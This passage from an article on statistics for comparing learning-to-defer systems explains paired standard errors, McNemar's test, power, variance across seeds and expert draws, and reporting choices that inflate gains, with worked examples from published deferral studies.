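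To use this advantage, researchers have to compare the systems case by case. A case counts +1 if only the first system is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. Let d be the share of discordant cases, those that count +1 or −1, and let g be the gain, the average of all these values. The average of their squares is d, so the variance is d − g², and the standard error of the gain is:

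√((d − g²)/n), or about √(d/n) when the gain is small

With 240 images and a disagreement rate of d = 6%, the paired standard error is 1.6 points, compared with 2.7 for the unpaired one. The paired error is smaller because the systems make many of the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, two systems with 90% accuracy would disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the images, and the paired standard error would also be 2.7 points.

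Two deferral systems should share many mistakes, because when both send an image to the expert and use the same recorded answer, they are both right or both wrong. Discordant cases, in which one system is right and the other is wrong, can arise only where the systems route an image differently or their classifiers give different answers.

Published accuracies don't show how many cases one system gets right and the other gets wrong. For systems that score 93.0% and 92.5%, these discordant cases could make up as little as 0.5% of the test set or as much as 14.5%. Readers therefore cannot calculate the paired standard error from the two accuracies alone, and Mozannar and colleagues published no counts of discordant cases. Miller recommends reporting the paired difference with its standard error and the correlation between the systems' scores.

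### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses the discordant cases to check whether one system is better than the other. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, the jointly trained team was right on 930 and the confidence comparison on 925. One possible breakdown is:

| | Confidence comparison right | Confidence comparison wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint training right** | 897 | 33 |
| **Joint training wrong** | 28 | 42 |

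The test ignores the 939 images on which both systems were right or both were wrong. If the systems were equally accurate, each of the other 61 images would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is the difference between the two discordant counts divided by the square root of their sum:

z = (33 − 28)/√(33 + 28) = 0.64

The half-point gain has a p-value of 0.52. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the systems were equally accurate, and a result is conventionally called significant when it is below 0.05. The paired standard error is 0.78 points, so a 95% interval for the gain runs from −1.0 to +2.0 points. To reach significance, the jointly trained system would have to be correct on at least 39 of the 61 discordant images, a gain of 1.7 points.

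The same half-point gain could be significant if the systems disagreed on only five images and the jointly trained system was right on all five. The usual version of the test then gives p = 0.025, but the exact version, which treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss, gives 0.063. The mid-p version, which counts the probability of the observed split at half weight, gives 0.031.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared these versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. The exact version's false positive rate averaged 2.0%, well below the permitted 5%, so it misses more real differences. The usual version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios but never went above 5.4%. The mid-p version's rate never exceeded 5%, and it was almost as good as the usual version at finding real differences. They recommend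 the mid-p version for any situation and advise against both the exact version and another common variant that uses a "continuity correction". *TRIAGE*, guidance from 2026 on reporting clinical AI results, also notes that the mid-p version is often preferred for small and moderate samples.

### How many cases a small gain needs

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a real gain of a certain size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. At the 5% level, the measured gain has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The true gain must therefore be about 2.8 standard errors. Substituting √(d/n) for the standard error and solving for n gives:

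n = 7.85 × d/gain²

If the systems disagree on 6% of cases, detecting a 1-point gain takes 7.85 × 0.06/0.01², or about 4,700 cases. Detecting half a point takes four times as many, about 18,800. The table shows how these numbers change with d:

| Discordant cases | Cases needed for 1 point | Cases needed for half a point | Smallest detectable gain, 240 cases | Smallest detectable gain, 2,000 cases |
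|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,600 | 6,300 | None | 0.9 points |
| 6% | 4,700 | 18,800 | 4.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 10% | 7,800 | 31,400 | 5.7 points | 2.0 points |
| 18% | 14,100 | 56,500 | 7.7 points | 2.7 points |

The entry is "None" because a gain can't be larger than the share of discordant cases. With d = 2% and 240 images, the gain required by the formula is 2.6 points, but the largest possible gain is 2 points.

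CAMELYON16 is close to this limit. With its 127 slides and d = 6%, the smallest detectable gain is about 6 points, so the better system would have to classify essentially all of the eight or so discordant slides correctly. The formula is rough for such small numbers. A more exact formula by Miettinen, which *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* uses for paired designs, gives 5.4 points for 127 slides and 4.2 for 240 images. Wilder and colleagues, who compared total loss instead of accuracy on these slides, found significant differences for their simpler models, which skip the value-of-information calculation. For the value-of-information models, they report only that p was below 0.15 for the largest difference in each of two settings, which is compatible with either a useful gain or no gain.

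Deferral papers rarely report disagreement, but research on language models offers two rough guides to whether 6% is realistic. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) fits a formula to the answers of ten models on GLUE, a set of language tasks. For a baseline with 90% accuracy and a 1-point gain, the formula predicts disagreement on 6.7% of cases. Wang found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to a(1 − a), where a is accuracy, which implies about 9% disagreement for the same baseline. At 96.5% accuracy, as on CIFAR-10H, the two guides give about 3%, and 2,000 test images could then be enough to detect a gain of 1.1 points.

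Larger test sets make smaller gains detectable. With d = 6%, the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images is enough to detect a gain of 0.7 points. Many experiments with simulated experts can use test sets of this size, so the choice of test cases is less of a problem for them than for most experiments with recorded human answers.

### Why weak tests overstate the gains they find

A test with low power usually misses a real gain. When it does detect one, the measured gain tends to be larger than the real one, because only an unusually large measured gain can reach significance.

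Card and colleagues work through a case with 500 test items, a true gain of 2 points and 10% disagreement. The standard error is 1.4 points, so a measured gain has to be at least 2.8 points to be significant. Any significant gain is therefore larger than the true gain. In their simulations, power was about 25%, and the significant differences were on average 1.9 times the true gain, or nearly 4 points. With 2,000 items, power rose to nearly 80% and the average exaggeration fell to 1.1 times.

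The problem is worse for the gains and test sets common in deferral research. Suppose researchers test a method with a true gain of 1 point on 240 images, with 6% disagreement. By a normal approximation, the test has a power of about 10%. Significant results would average 3.8 points in size, and about one in twenty of them would favour the worse method. A significant 4-point gain from such an experiment would be some evidence that the method helps, but a poor estimate of the size of the gain.

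This exaggeration comes from selecting results by significance, and it can happen without dishonesty or calculation errors. A similar selection happens when authors emphasise their largest differences without running a test.

### Power in published machine-learning research

Card and colleagues examined GLUE papers that claimed improvements over the previous best system. On a paraphrase task with 1,725 test cases, the average claimed improvement was 0.63 points, while the smallest detectable improvement was about 1.62. On a sentiment task with 1,821 cases, the average claim was 0.57 points and the smallest detectable improvement was 1.02. They estimated that only 46% of the comparisons across all tasks had adequate power. They had to predict how often the systems disagreed, because most papers published neither a significance test nor the individual answers.

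The same problem appears in medical imaging, which is closer to the usual applications of deferral. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke et al., 2025) analysed 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference in the field. Among the classification papers, the median improvement in accuracy was 1 point and the median test set had 500 images. Only 13% of them included a significance test. For 86%, the estimated probability that the new method was not really better than the runner-up exceeded 5%, and for 58% it exceeded 30%.

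These percentages count papers whose evidence fell short of a threshold, so they do not mean that 86% of the claims were false. The calculation assumes no prior reason to expect either method to be better. It also relies on disagreement rates from other data, although the conclusion held when Christodoulou and colleagues varied those rates. They estimate that showing a 1-point improvement takes a test set of at least 4,000 images, eight times the median. That is close to the 4,700 calculated above, although they used a different criterion.

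The problem persists in language model evaluation. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models. It found that a third of the differences between models in neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Among studies of people working with AI, Xu and colleagues are unusual in having calculated their study's statistical power.

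Current guidance is to calculate power before running an experiment. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on an example in which 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference. The example uses a variance of 1/9, but its assumptions give 1/12, so 727 questions would be enough. Detecting a 1-point gain would take nine times as many, about 6,500, so 1,000 cases is a low target for deferral research.

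Validation data can provide the value of d that the calculation needs. Card and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between disagreement on validation and test data among systems submitted to a question-answering leaderboard. They warn against calculating power afterwards from the observed gain, since this only restates the p-value. It is better to start from the smallest gain that would matter in practice. If the available test set is too small to detect that gain, they advise using a larger one or considering carefully whether to run the comparison. Wang recommends that benchmark maintainers release every system's answer to every question, so that others can make paired comparisons.

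### Whether repeated splits enlarge the sample

Researchers often repeat an experiment on several random splits, which increases the number of images tested, but the test sets overlap because they are drawn from the same collection. Mozannar and colleagues used five splits of ImageNet-16H, which has 1,200 photographs, with 240 test images in each split. On average, five such splits test about 810 different photographs, and about 315 of those appear in more than one test set.

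Repeating the split still helps because it covers more of the dataset and averages out some of the random variation in training. However, the splits overlap, so their results are not independent and the usual standard error needs a correction. Repetition also cannot provide more information about new cases than the whole dataset contains. Even if all 1,200 photographs counted as independent test cases, the smallest detectable gain at d = 6% would be 2.0 points.

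Under the same generous assumption, with disagreement rates estimated by Wang's rule, the difference between the new loss and the confidence comparison is still below the detectable size on all nine human-labelled tasks in the benchmark. The rule may overestimate disagreement between systems that share an expert, so some of these comparisons could detect smaller differences than this calculation suggests. The benchmark's discordant cases would have to be published to settle the question.

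Retraining with new seeds and testing on the same fixed cases does even less to address this uncertainty. Wang gives the example of two models that never change their answers, where one gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other gets 52. Repeating the test would produce the same 2-point gap every time. Yet a new set of 100 questions would typically move each score by about 5 points, so the gap is poor evidence that the second model is better. Wang criticises the confidence intervals published for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 tasks for AI agents, because they measure only the variation between runs.

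## Variation across training runs, data splits and expert draws

Repeating a learning-to-defer experiment on the same test cases rarely gives exactly the same gain, because the result also depends on randomness in training, which cases are in the training set and how the expert happened to answer. Researchers usually vary only some of these factors, so error bars that look alike can reflect different kinds of uncertainty.

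### Sources of variation

Four things can change when researchers repeat an experiment:

- The training run. Different starting weights and a different order of training cases produce slightly different classifiers and rejectors.
- The split. A new division of the data changes both the cases the system learns from and the cases that determine its score.
- The expert's answers. A simulated expert with 70% accuracy gets a different 70% of the cases right in every draw. The rejector learns from these answers, and they also determine the score on deferred test cases.
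- The choice of annotator. When several people have labelled each case, researchers have to choose whose answer counts.

If they pick a new person for every image, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, but if one person answers all the deferred images, nothing cancels. Given the 5.3-point standard deviation between CIFAR-10H workers, a team that defers 40% of its images to one randomly chosen worker would vary by about 2 points depending on the worker, even with an unlimited number of images. (This assumes that workers differ as much on the deferred images as on the rest.)

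### Adding up the variances

Suppose the measured gain is the true gain plus three independent chance effects, from the training run, the expert draw and the test cases. Averaging over R runs divides the variance of the run effect by R, and the same goes for D draws and n cases. The variances of independent effects add up, so:

variance of the estimated gain ≈ run variance/R + draw variance/D + case variance/n

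All three variances describe the difference between two systems, so a lucky set of expert answers that helps both equally doesn't change the gain. The case variance is roughly the share of discordant cases. That share is slightly too high an estimate because some disagreements come from chance in a particular run or draw.

For example, take a standard deviation of 0.4 points across runs and 0.3 points across draws, with disagreement on 3% of cases. With 3 runs, 5 draws and 2,000 test cases, the three terms are 0.053, 0.018 and 0.150 squared points. They sum to 0.221, which gives a standard error of 0.47 points. Ten times as many runs and draws would lower it only to 0.40, while four times as many test cases would lower it to 0.33.

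The formula fails when the effects are not independent. For instance, a seed may give poor results only with certain expert answers. If researchers combine every seed with every draw, this interaction adds a fourth term, its variance divided by R × D. If each run uses its own draw, the spread between runs already includes both effects, so a separate draw term would count the draws twice.

The draw variance can also depend on the test set size, n. When each image gets its own randomly chosen annotator, a larger test set averages out more of the randomness in those choices, so a draw variance measured on 2,000 images would overestimate the variance on 10,000.

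### What published error bars cover

The table shows what researchers repeated in nine papers, five of them from 2025 or 2026.

| Study and data | Repetitions | What changed between them |
|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag (2020), chest X-rays | 10 | Expert's answers |
| Same authors, CIFAR-10H | 10 | Split |
| Bansal and colleagues (2020) | 50 | Split |
| Mozannar and colleagues (2023), human-labelled tasks | 5 | Split |
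| Alves and colleagues (2024), each team of analysts | 25 | Review histories and analysts' capacities |
| *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) | 5 | Run |
| Montreuil and colleagues (2026), CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and forest types | 4 | Seed |
| Same authors, CIFAR-10H | 15 | Seed (3) and expert's answers (5) |
| *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) | 5 | Seed |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 3 | Seed |
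| *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) | 5 | Run |

Only the CIFAR-10H experiment of Montreuil and colleagues varies the seed and the expert's answers separately.

Mozannar and Sontag's error bars for chest X-rays cover only the randomness of the simulated expert. Their test set had about 22,000 images, so this randomness would mostly average out, and the bars would be narrow even if retraining the networks moved the curves a lot. The ± in their table of AU-ROC gains seems to mean something else. With one of the experts, the average gain for an enlarged heart is 0.032 ± 0.024, and 0.024 is probably the spread of the gain across levels of coverage. If so, readers can infer little from it about how precisely they measured the average.

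Mozannar and colleagues gave standard errors from ten trials on artificial data, but no error bars for their main results on human-labelled tasks. The 2026 papers are clearer about what their error bars mean, but they don't all use the same measure. Montreuil and colleagues report standard deviations, while *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* reports standard errors over five seeds, which are 2.2 times smaller than the standard deviations of the same results.

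Estimates of spread from so few runs are rough. If results follow a normal curve, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.5 to 6.3 times the measured one with three seeds, and from 0.6 to 2.9 times with five. On Fashion-MNIST, the standard deviation of the new loss over four seeds was 0.25 points with 8 experts, 0.11 with 16 and 0.05 with 32. The extra experts were exact copies, so this fivefold drop could be largely due to chance.

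Repeating an experiment in many closely related versions does not make up for having few seeds. On Fashion-MNIST, Montreuil and colleagues found that the new loss beat the cross-entropy loss in all 36 comparisons, but these came from four seeds, each used with three numbers of experts and three network designs. They rightly decline to treat the comparisons as 36 independent results. Four wins out of four would give a p-value as high as 0.125 in a two-sided sign test. The size of the gap is better evidence. It was at least 2.2 points on average, while the standard deviations between seeds were 0.6 points or less.

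### Three seeds and five draws on CIFAR-10H

For their CIFAR-10H experiment, Montreuil and colleagues trained a network on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and then froze it, so each deferral method trained only a final linear layer. They split the 10,000 human-labelled images once, into 6,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing.

For each image, Montreuil and colleagues drew 5, 10 or 20 of the recorded human answers and assigned each one to an expert slot. The same slot can hold answers from different workers on different images, so all slots are equally accurate on average, and a rejector with 20 slots has no better expert to find than one with 5. They made five such draws for each number of slots and trained every method with three seeds on each draw, for a total of 45 runs per method.

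The main table covers only one of the five draws. With 5 slots, the new loss reached 96.2% ± 0.2 and the best older method, asymmetric softmax, reached 96.0% ± 0.2. With 20 slots, the new loss reached 96.2% ± 0.3 and the one-vs-all loss reached 96.0% ± 0.4. The ± values are standard deviations over three seeds.

A gap of 0.2 points is four images out of 2,000. If the seeds affect the two methods independently, the standard error of the gap is 0.16 points with 5 slots and 0.29 with 20. The 95% intervals run from about −0.25 to 0.65 points with 5 slots and from −0.6 to 1.0 with 20, so the results do not show which method is better. These intervals account only for variation across training seeds, with the human answers and test images held fixed.

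The complete results include the other four draws. In the next table, accuracies are averages over all 15 runs, and ± is the standard deviation across the five draws after averaging over seeds. The last column is calculated as if the draws affected the two methods independently.

| Expert slots | New loss | Best older method | Gain (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.06% ± 0.36 | 95.91% ± 0.33 (one-vs-all) | 0.15 | 0.22 |
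| 10 | 95.96% ± 0.39 | 95.71% ± 0.28 (winner-take-all) | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 95.99% ± 0.37 | 95.66% ± 0.34 (one-vs-all) | 0.33 | 0.22 |

(The winner-take-all loss rewards only one correct expert per image.) None of the three gains is as large as two standard errors. The true standard errors may be smaller, because all methods used the same five draws and a lucky draw probably helped all of them. Montreuil and colleagues do not publish the gain for each draw, so the true standard errors can't be calculated. For the gain to be significant, the two methods' accuracies would need a correlation across draws of at least 0.72 with 20 slots and 0.94 with 5 slots. Correlations this high are possible, but two methods can defer the same image to different slots and so get different people's answers, which could lower the correlation.

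These results also allow a rough separation of the effects of seeds and draws. The variance between draw averages is the draw variance plus a third of the seed variance, since each average covers three seeds. For the new loss with 5 slots, the draw variance is about 0.36² − 0.2²/3 = 0.116, a standard deviation of 0.34 points. The results for 10 and 20 slots are nearly the same. Changing the human answers therefore changed the new loss's accuracy somewhat more than changing the seed, which gave a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points. The seed figures are less certain because they come from a single draw.

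A standard deviation of 0.34 points is about seven test images. The team made around 80 errors on the test set, and if errors are rare and independent, a count of 80 has a standard deviation of about nine. Almost all of the variation between draws may therefore come from using different expert answers for the deferred test images, with no change in what the rejector learned.

Other findings from this experiment are clearer. One of the older losses deferred every image, so its score of 94.8% to 95.0% is what always asking a human achieves. The new loss scored 1.0 to 1.2 points higher, a difference of more than four standard errors by the same calculation. This is close to the 1.1 points that Mozannar and Sontag's best system gained over always asking in 2020. The new loss also deferred less than each older deferral method in at least 44 of 45 matched runs. In the runs with a single seed, it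 deferred a little under half of the images, while every older method deferred at least 60% on average. Its main advantage on this dataset is that it needs fewer consultations.

### One seed, and a classifier that failed

Montreuil and colleagues also report a separate set of runs with one seed on each of the five draws. From these runs, they conclude that the gap between the new loss and the one-vs-all loss widens as the number of slots grows. The table shows the gap in points, calculated from each set of published results:

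| Runs | 5 slots | 10 slots | 20 slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seed, five draws | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Three seeds, one draw | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Three seeds, five draws | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The gap grows steadily only in the first row. With the most complete data, it is largest at 10 slots, so the trend is probably noise.

In the single-seed runs with 10 slots, the classifier trained with the one-vs-all loss had an average accuracy of 79.9% with a standard deviation of 20.3 points. One standard deviation above the average is more than 100%, so the results are unlikely to be spread evenly around it. The two numbers fit four runs with the usual accuracy of about 89% and one failed run with about 43.5%. In the larger set of runs, the lowest accuracy of this classifier was also 43.5%.

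The problem was hardly visible in system accuracy, which averaged 95.4% with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. Average coverage was 28.5% ± 16.4, which fits four runs at about 36% and one that deferred nearly everything. In that run, the team stayed accurate because people answered in place of the failed classifier, but this would have taken far more of their time.

The cross-entropy loss had a similar failure with 20 slots, where the classifier's accuracy of 74.2% ± 33.1 suggests four normal runs and one at about 15%. When Montreuil and colleagues repeated the experiment, the classifier's accuracy stayed between 88.5% and 89.3% in all 45 runs. These included the original seed with the same five draws, so a seed does not always reproduce the same run. The paper does not identify the cause, but it may be that graphics processors can add numbers in varying order, which creates rounding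 differences that can grow during training.

Failures like these make the variance formula unreliable because they are rare and large. If a method fails in one run out of five, three seeds have a 51% chance of showing no failure. The measured run variance would then be tiny, and one more run could increase it many times over.

### Correcting for overlapping splits

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) tested their method on CIFAR-10H over ten random half-splits. Their best system scored 96.29% ± 0.25 and the confidence comparison scored 95.09% ± 0.40, a gain of 1.20 points. If the ± is a standard deviation and the two methods vary independently, the gain has a standard deviation of √(0.25² + 0.40²) = 0.47 points across splits. If the ten splits are also independent, the standard error is 0.47/√10 = 0.15 points, which puts the gain 8 standard errors from zero.

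However, any two of these splits share 2,500 of their 5,000 test images on average, and their training halves overlap just as much. If the dataset happens to favour one method, it will tend to do so in all ten splits.

Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a common correction for this. Let ρ be the correlation between the gains from two splits, and σ² the variance of the gain from one split. The average over K splits then has the variance

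σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

The observed variance between splits, s², is smaller than σ² because whatever the splits share moves all the gains together. On average, s² equals (1 − ρ)σ², and substituting this gives s² × (1/K + ρ/(1 − ρ)). Nadeau and Bengio approximate ρ by the test set's share of the data, which leads to:

corrected variance = s² × (1/K + test cases/training cases)

For ten half-splits, the factor in brackets is 1/10 + 5,000/5,000 = 1.1 instead of 0.1. The corrected standard error is 0.49 points, and the gain is 2.4 standard errors from zero. With nine degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.04 and the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 2.3 points. The method probably beats this baseline, but the size of the gain is much less certain than the uncorrected standard error implies. Using 1,000 splits instead of ten would reduce the corrected standard error by less than 5%.

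The corrected result depends on three assumptions:

- The two methods vary independently. They probably don't, since they share test images. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the gain would be 3.3 standard errors from zero.
- Only the 5,000 training images with human answers count. Both methods also used the 50,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 training images. Including these would raise the result to 5.8 standard errors, but they were the same in every split, whereas the correction assumes that all the training data change.
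- The ± is a standard deviation, which the paper does not say. This seems likely, because testing a system with 96.29% accuracy on 5,000 random images should give a standard deviation of about 0.27 points. If the ± were a standard error, the corrected gain would be only 0.8 standard errors from zero.

The same correction weakens the evidence for their 0.49-point gain on hate speech (92.91% ± 0.17 against 92.42% ± 0.40). With five splits, each using 60% of the tweets for training and 30% for testing, the gain falls from 2.5 standard errors to 1.3. In the 2023 benchmark, where Mozannar and colleagues used 70% for training and 20% for testing, the correction would make each standard error about 1.6 times as large. They did not publish standard deviations, so readers cannot apply the correction to the individual gains.

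### Replaying a drifting expert

Simulation can remove almost all the variation that comes from random draws at test time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* introduces systems that account for how far an expert is into a session, and compares them with a standard system that ignores time. On CIFAR-10, the simulated experts follow the accuracy curves of three real workers over 50 steps. For every trained system, the researchers generated 20,000 test sequences, each with 50 random test images and new expert answers.

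The variance of a single right-or-wrong result is at most 0.25, so the standard error of the accuracy at one step is at most √(0.25/20,000), or 0.35 points. Pooling all five seeds lowers this limit to 0.16 points. The main results average over all 50 steps, which reduces the simulation error further. All systems also ran on the same sequences. The paper concludes that the differences in its results reflect the trained models and not noise in the evaluation.

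That is true for these images and accuracy curves. But every seed's evaluation drew a million images from a test set of 10,000, so each image appeared about 100 times. If two systems disagree on 6% of images, the difference in their accuracy on a test set of 10,000 has a standard error of about 0.24 points. The gains over the standard system, from 0.9 to 3.5 points, are large compared with this error. The two time-aware systems differ by at most 0.14 points, which is less than the error, and the paper describes them as performing similarly.

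For hate speech, the researchers drew the simulated expert's answers only once, so the error bars reflect only the variation between seeds. The smallest gain was 0.40 points, for a system with a separate model for each time step and an expert who improves with practice. This is 2.5 standard errors from zero when only the variation between seeds is counted. Including the sampling error from the test set of about 7,400 tweets reduces this to 1.2 standard errors, assuming the systems disagree on 6% of the tweets.

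The simulated experts also get easy and hard images right equally often, because their accuracy depends only on the time step. To check this simplification, the researchers replayed the 200 answers that each worker had actually given, in their original order. They calculated intervals with a block bootstrap, which repeatedly builds new datasets by drawing blocks of ten consecutive answers at random. Keeping neighbouring answers together matters because a worker who has stopped paying attention tends to make several mistakes in a row. The table shows the gain of the system with a recurrent network, which can carry information from one step to the next:

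| Worker | Gain with simulated answers | Gain with real answers | 95% interval for real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 3.3 points | 3.8 points | 1.7 to 6.0 |
| 1004 | 2.2 points | 1.8 points | 0.5 to 3.3 |
| 54 | 0.9 points | 0.8 points | −0.3 to 1.9 |

The gains are similar, but the intervals for real answers are roughly 4 to 16 times as wide as those calculated from variation across seeds in the simulation. For worker 54, the real answers are compatible with no gain.

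The replay is also not a fully independent test, because the researchers built each accuracy curve from the same 200 answers that they later replayed. The time-aware systems therefore used curves that already reflected when each worker would start making mistakes. Worker 454, for example, was nearly perfect for about 120 answers and then became much less accurate. In another session, the same worker might lose concentration much earlier or not at all. None of the intervals include this uncertainty, because each worker has only one recorded session.

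## Choices that can inflate a reported gain

When researchers make several comparisons and report the most favourable one, the reported gain is too large on average, even if every number is correct and the paper discloses every choice. Error bars don't account for this selection, because they only show how much a result would vary if researchers repeated the same comparison.

### The best of several settings

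Suppose five settings of a method all have a true accuracy of 93.0%, and chance gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If a single result has probability p of falling below some value, all five fall below it with probability p⁵. Setting p⁵ to one half gives p = 0.87, which corresponds to a value 1.13 standard deviations above the true accuracy. The best of the five results is therefore above 93.45% half the time, and it averages 93.47%. Reporting only the best setting inflates the method's gain over a baseline run once by about half a point on average.

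| Equal settings tried | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bonus with 0.4 points of noise | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

These values assume independent errors. Settings tested on the same cases have partly correlated errors, and a correlation of 0.75 would halve the bonus. The bonus also shrinks when one setting is truly much better than the others, because chance then rarely changes which one comes first.

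Choosing the best of three settings probably added very little to the 6.39-point gain on artificial data that Mozannar and Sontag reported in 2020. They tried α = 0, 0.5 and 1, and they state that the gain is for the best of the three. Its confidence interval implies a standard error of about 1.4 points, so choosing among three equally good settings would add at most 1.2 points on average. But α = 0 was about six points ahead of the other two settings, which only matched the confidence comparison, so the gain applies only to α = 0.

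The published CIFAR-10 results cover both α = 0.5 and α = 1. Setting α to 0.5 gave better results for every k from 1 to 9, so its advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

The usual safeguard is to choose the setting on validation data and score it on separate test data, where earlier luck doesn't help. Mozannar and Sontag did this for hate speech and chest X-rays. Montreuil and colleagues published results that show how much the safeguard matters. On Fashion-MNIST, they tried eight values for the weight that their loss gives to learning about the experts:

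| Experts | Weight fixed at 1 | Weight chosen on validation data | Best weight on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.93% | 95.80% | 95.93% |
| 16 | 95.85% | 95.87% | 95.94% |
| 32 | 95.85% | 95.89% | 96.07% |

Choosing the weight on test data instead of validation data would have added 0.07 to 0.18 points. That matters because the reported gains over the best older loss on CIFAR-10H were only 0.15 to 0.33 points.

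Tuning on a small validation set can easily miss the best setting, but it doesn't inflate the test result. ImageNet-16H had about 120 validation photographs in the 2023 benchmark, so an accuracy of 80% had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

### The operating point and the measure

Most deferral systems can run at any coverage, so researchers have to choose the coverage at which to score them. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and Sontag ranked the test images by how strongly the system favoured deferral, then calculated AU-ROC at each level of coverage. One of their two measures compares each method's highest AU-ROC, which means choosing its coverage on the test set. They disclose this and also report the average over all levels, which avoids the choice.

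The expert answers every case at one end of such a curve, and the classifier does at the other. The highest point is at least as high as both ends, so this measure can never show a team doing worse than its better member. It can also make random deferral look useful. Suppose a classifier and an expert each get 900 of 1,000 images right, with independent errors, so exactly one of them is right on 18% of the images. As a random rejector hands over one image at a time, the team's score rises and falls before returning to 900. Its highest point averages about 0.63 × √(0.18 × 1,000), or 8 images, above 900. That looks like a gain of 0.8 percentage points, but the average gain at a coverage fixed in advance would be zero.

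The X-ray test set had about 22,000 images, which reduces this bonus to roughly 0.2 points of accuracy, though AU-ROC behaves somewhat differently. Both methods also receive the bonus, so most of it cancels when they are compared. The choice of measure still changes individual results considerably. For an enlarged heart, switching from the average over coverage to the highest points cut the gain from 0.032 to 0.002 with one simulated expert and raised it from 0.027 to 0.042 with another. For the second expert, the gains between highest points in the paper's text also differ from those in its table by up to 0.003, which is as large as some of the smallest gains in the table.

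Mozannar and colleagues drew similar curves in 2023, but the accuracies in their summary table use thresholds set before testing. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* describes another option, which is to pick the threshold that gives a target deferral rate on validation data. It also plots accuracy at every deferral rate, averaged over 11 runs, with larger neural networks as the experts. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, an older two-stage method did well when it deferred less than about 30% of the images, but it was much worse than the paper's own method at higher rates. Tests at 20% and 60% deferral could therefore lead to opposite recommendations.

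The cut-off for a diagnosis matters too. In their glaucoma study, Wundram and Baumgartner counted an image as glaucoma when the model's score exceeded 0.5. They used balanced accuracy at this cut-off because they found it more reliable than AU-ROC when only 3% of the images show the disease. Before any deferral, the two measures ranked the methods differently:

| Method | AU-ROC | Balanced accuracy |
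|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks | 0.852 | 0.735 |
| SWAG | 0.838 | 0.766 |
| Learned deferral, one stage | 0.836 | 0.746 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.827 | 0.766 |
| Learned deferral, two stages | 0.818 | 0.711 |
| Output probability only | 0.810 | 0.735 |
| Bayesian network | 0.799 | 0.674 |

The ensemble was best at ranking images but recognised only 49% of the glaucoma cases at the 0.5 cut-off. A different cut-off might have placed it much higher in the second column. The two-stage learned method did better than the plain output probability on one measure and worse on the other.

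### Which experts and tasks count

Mozannar and Sontag reported an average gain of 1.60 points on CIFAR-100, but this average includes only experts who knew 30 to 90 of the 100 classes. Across all ten experts, the average gain is 1.17 points. Mozannar and Sontag state the range, add that the methods performed on par outside it, and give every result in an appendix.

It is reasonable to expect little gain at the extremes of expert strength. An expert who knows 10 classes can rarely help, and one who is right 94% of the time on every class should handle almost everything, because the classifier was only 79% accurate. This reasoning could have justified choosing the range before the experiment, but choosing it afterwards can inflate the average gain. Dropping the three lowest of ten results raises the mean by 0.18 points on average, even if the results differ only by 0.4 points of noise. Here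 the increase was nearly 0.5 points, so the gain probably depends on the expert's strength. The figure of 1.60 is a reasonable estimate for experts of middling strength, but not for experts in general.

The design of a simulated expert can matter much more. Montreuil and colleagues built several artificial tests and state that each one isolates a weakness of a particular older loss. The table shows how far their new loss was ahead of two of those losses, calculated from the published accuracies:

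| Artificial test | Gain over one-vs-all (points) | Gain over winner-take-all (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 nested experts who add nothing to the best one | 29.4 | 23.8 |
| A generalist and a specialist in a rare group | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Four experts, each best in one sector | 8.1 | 12.8 |

The winner-take-all loss came second in the first test, but in the second test the one-vs-all loss beat it and tied with the new loss. A paper that reported only one of these tests would give a very different impression of both the new loss and its closest competitor. The tests are good evidence of how each loss fails, but they can't show how often real experts cause such failures.

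Leaving out real tasks can also inflate a reported gain. Mozannar and colleagues omitted from their 2023 summary table the two X-ray findings on which no method beat the radiologist. On both, the model trained with their new loss sent the images to the radiologist, so including these tasks would not necessarily have made it compare worse with other methods. But it would have weakened the claim that human–AI teams often beat both the human alone and the AI alone.

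### Baselines that work badly

A large gain can also come from a baseline that performs badly in the new experiment. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge this for differentiable triage, which trains the classifier only on cases where its loss is lower than the human's. If 60% of people label an image correctly, the human's loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. But Mozannar and colleagues had only one recorded answer per image, so they had to use a loss of 0 if it was right and 1 if it was wrong. Which images the classifier learns from therefore depends on who happened to answer.

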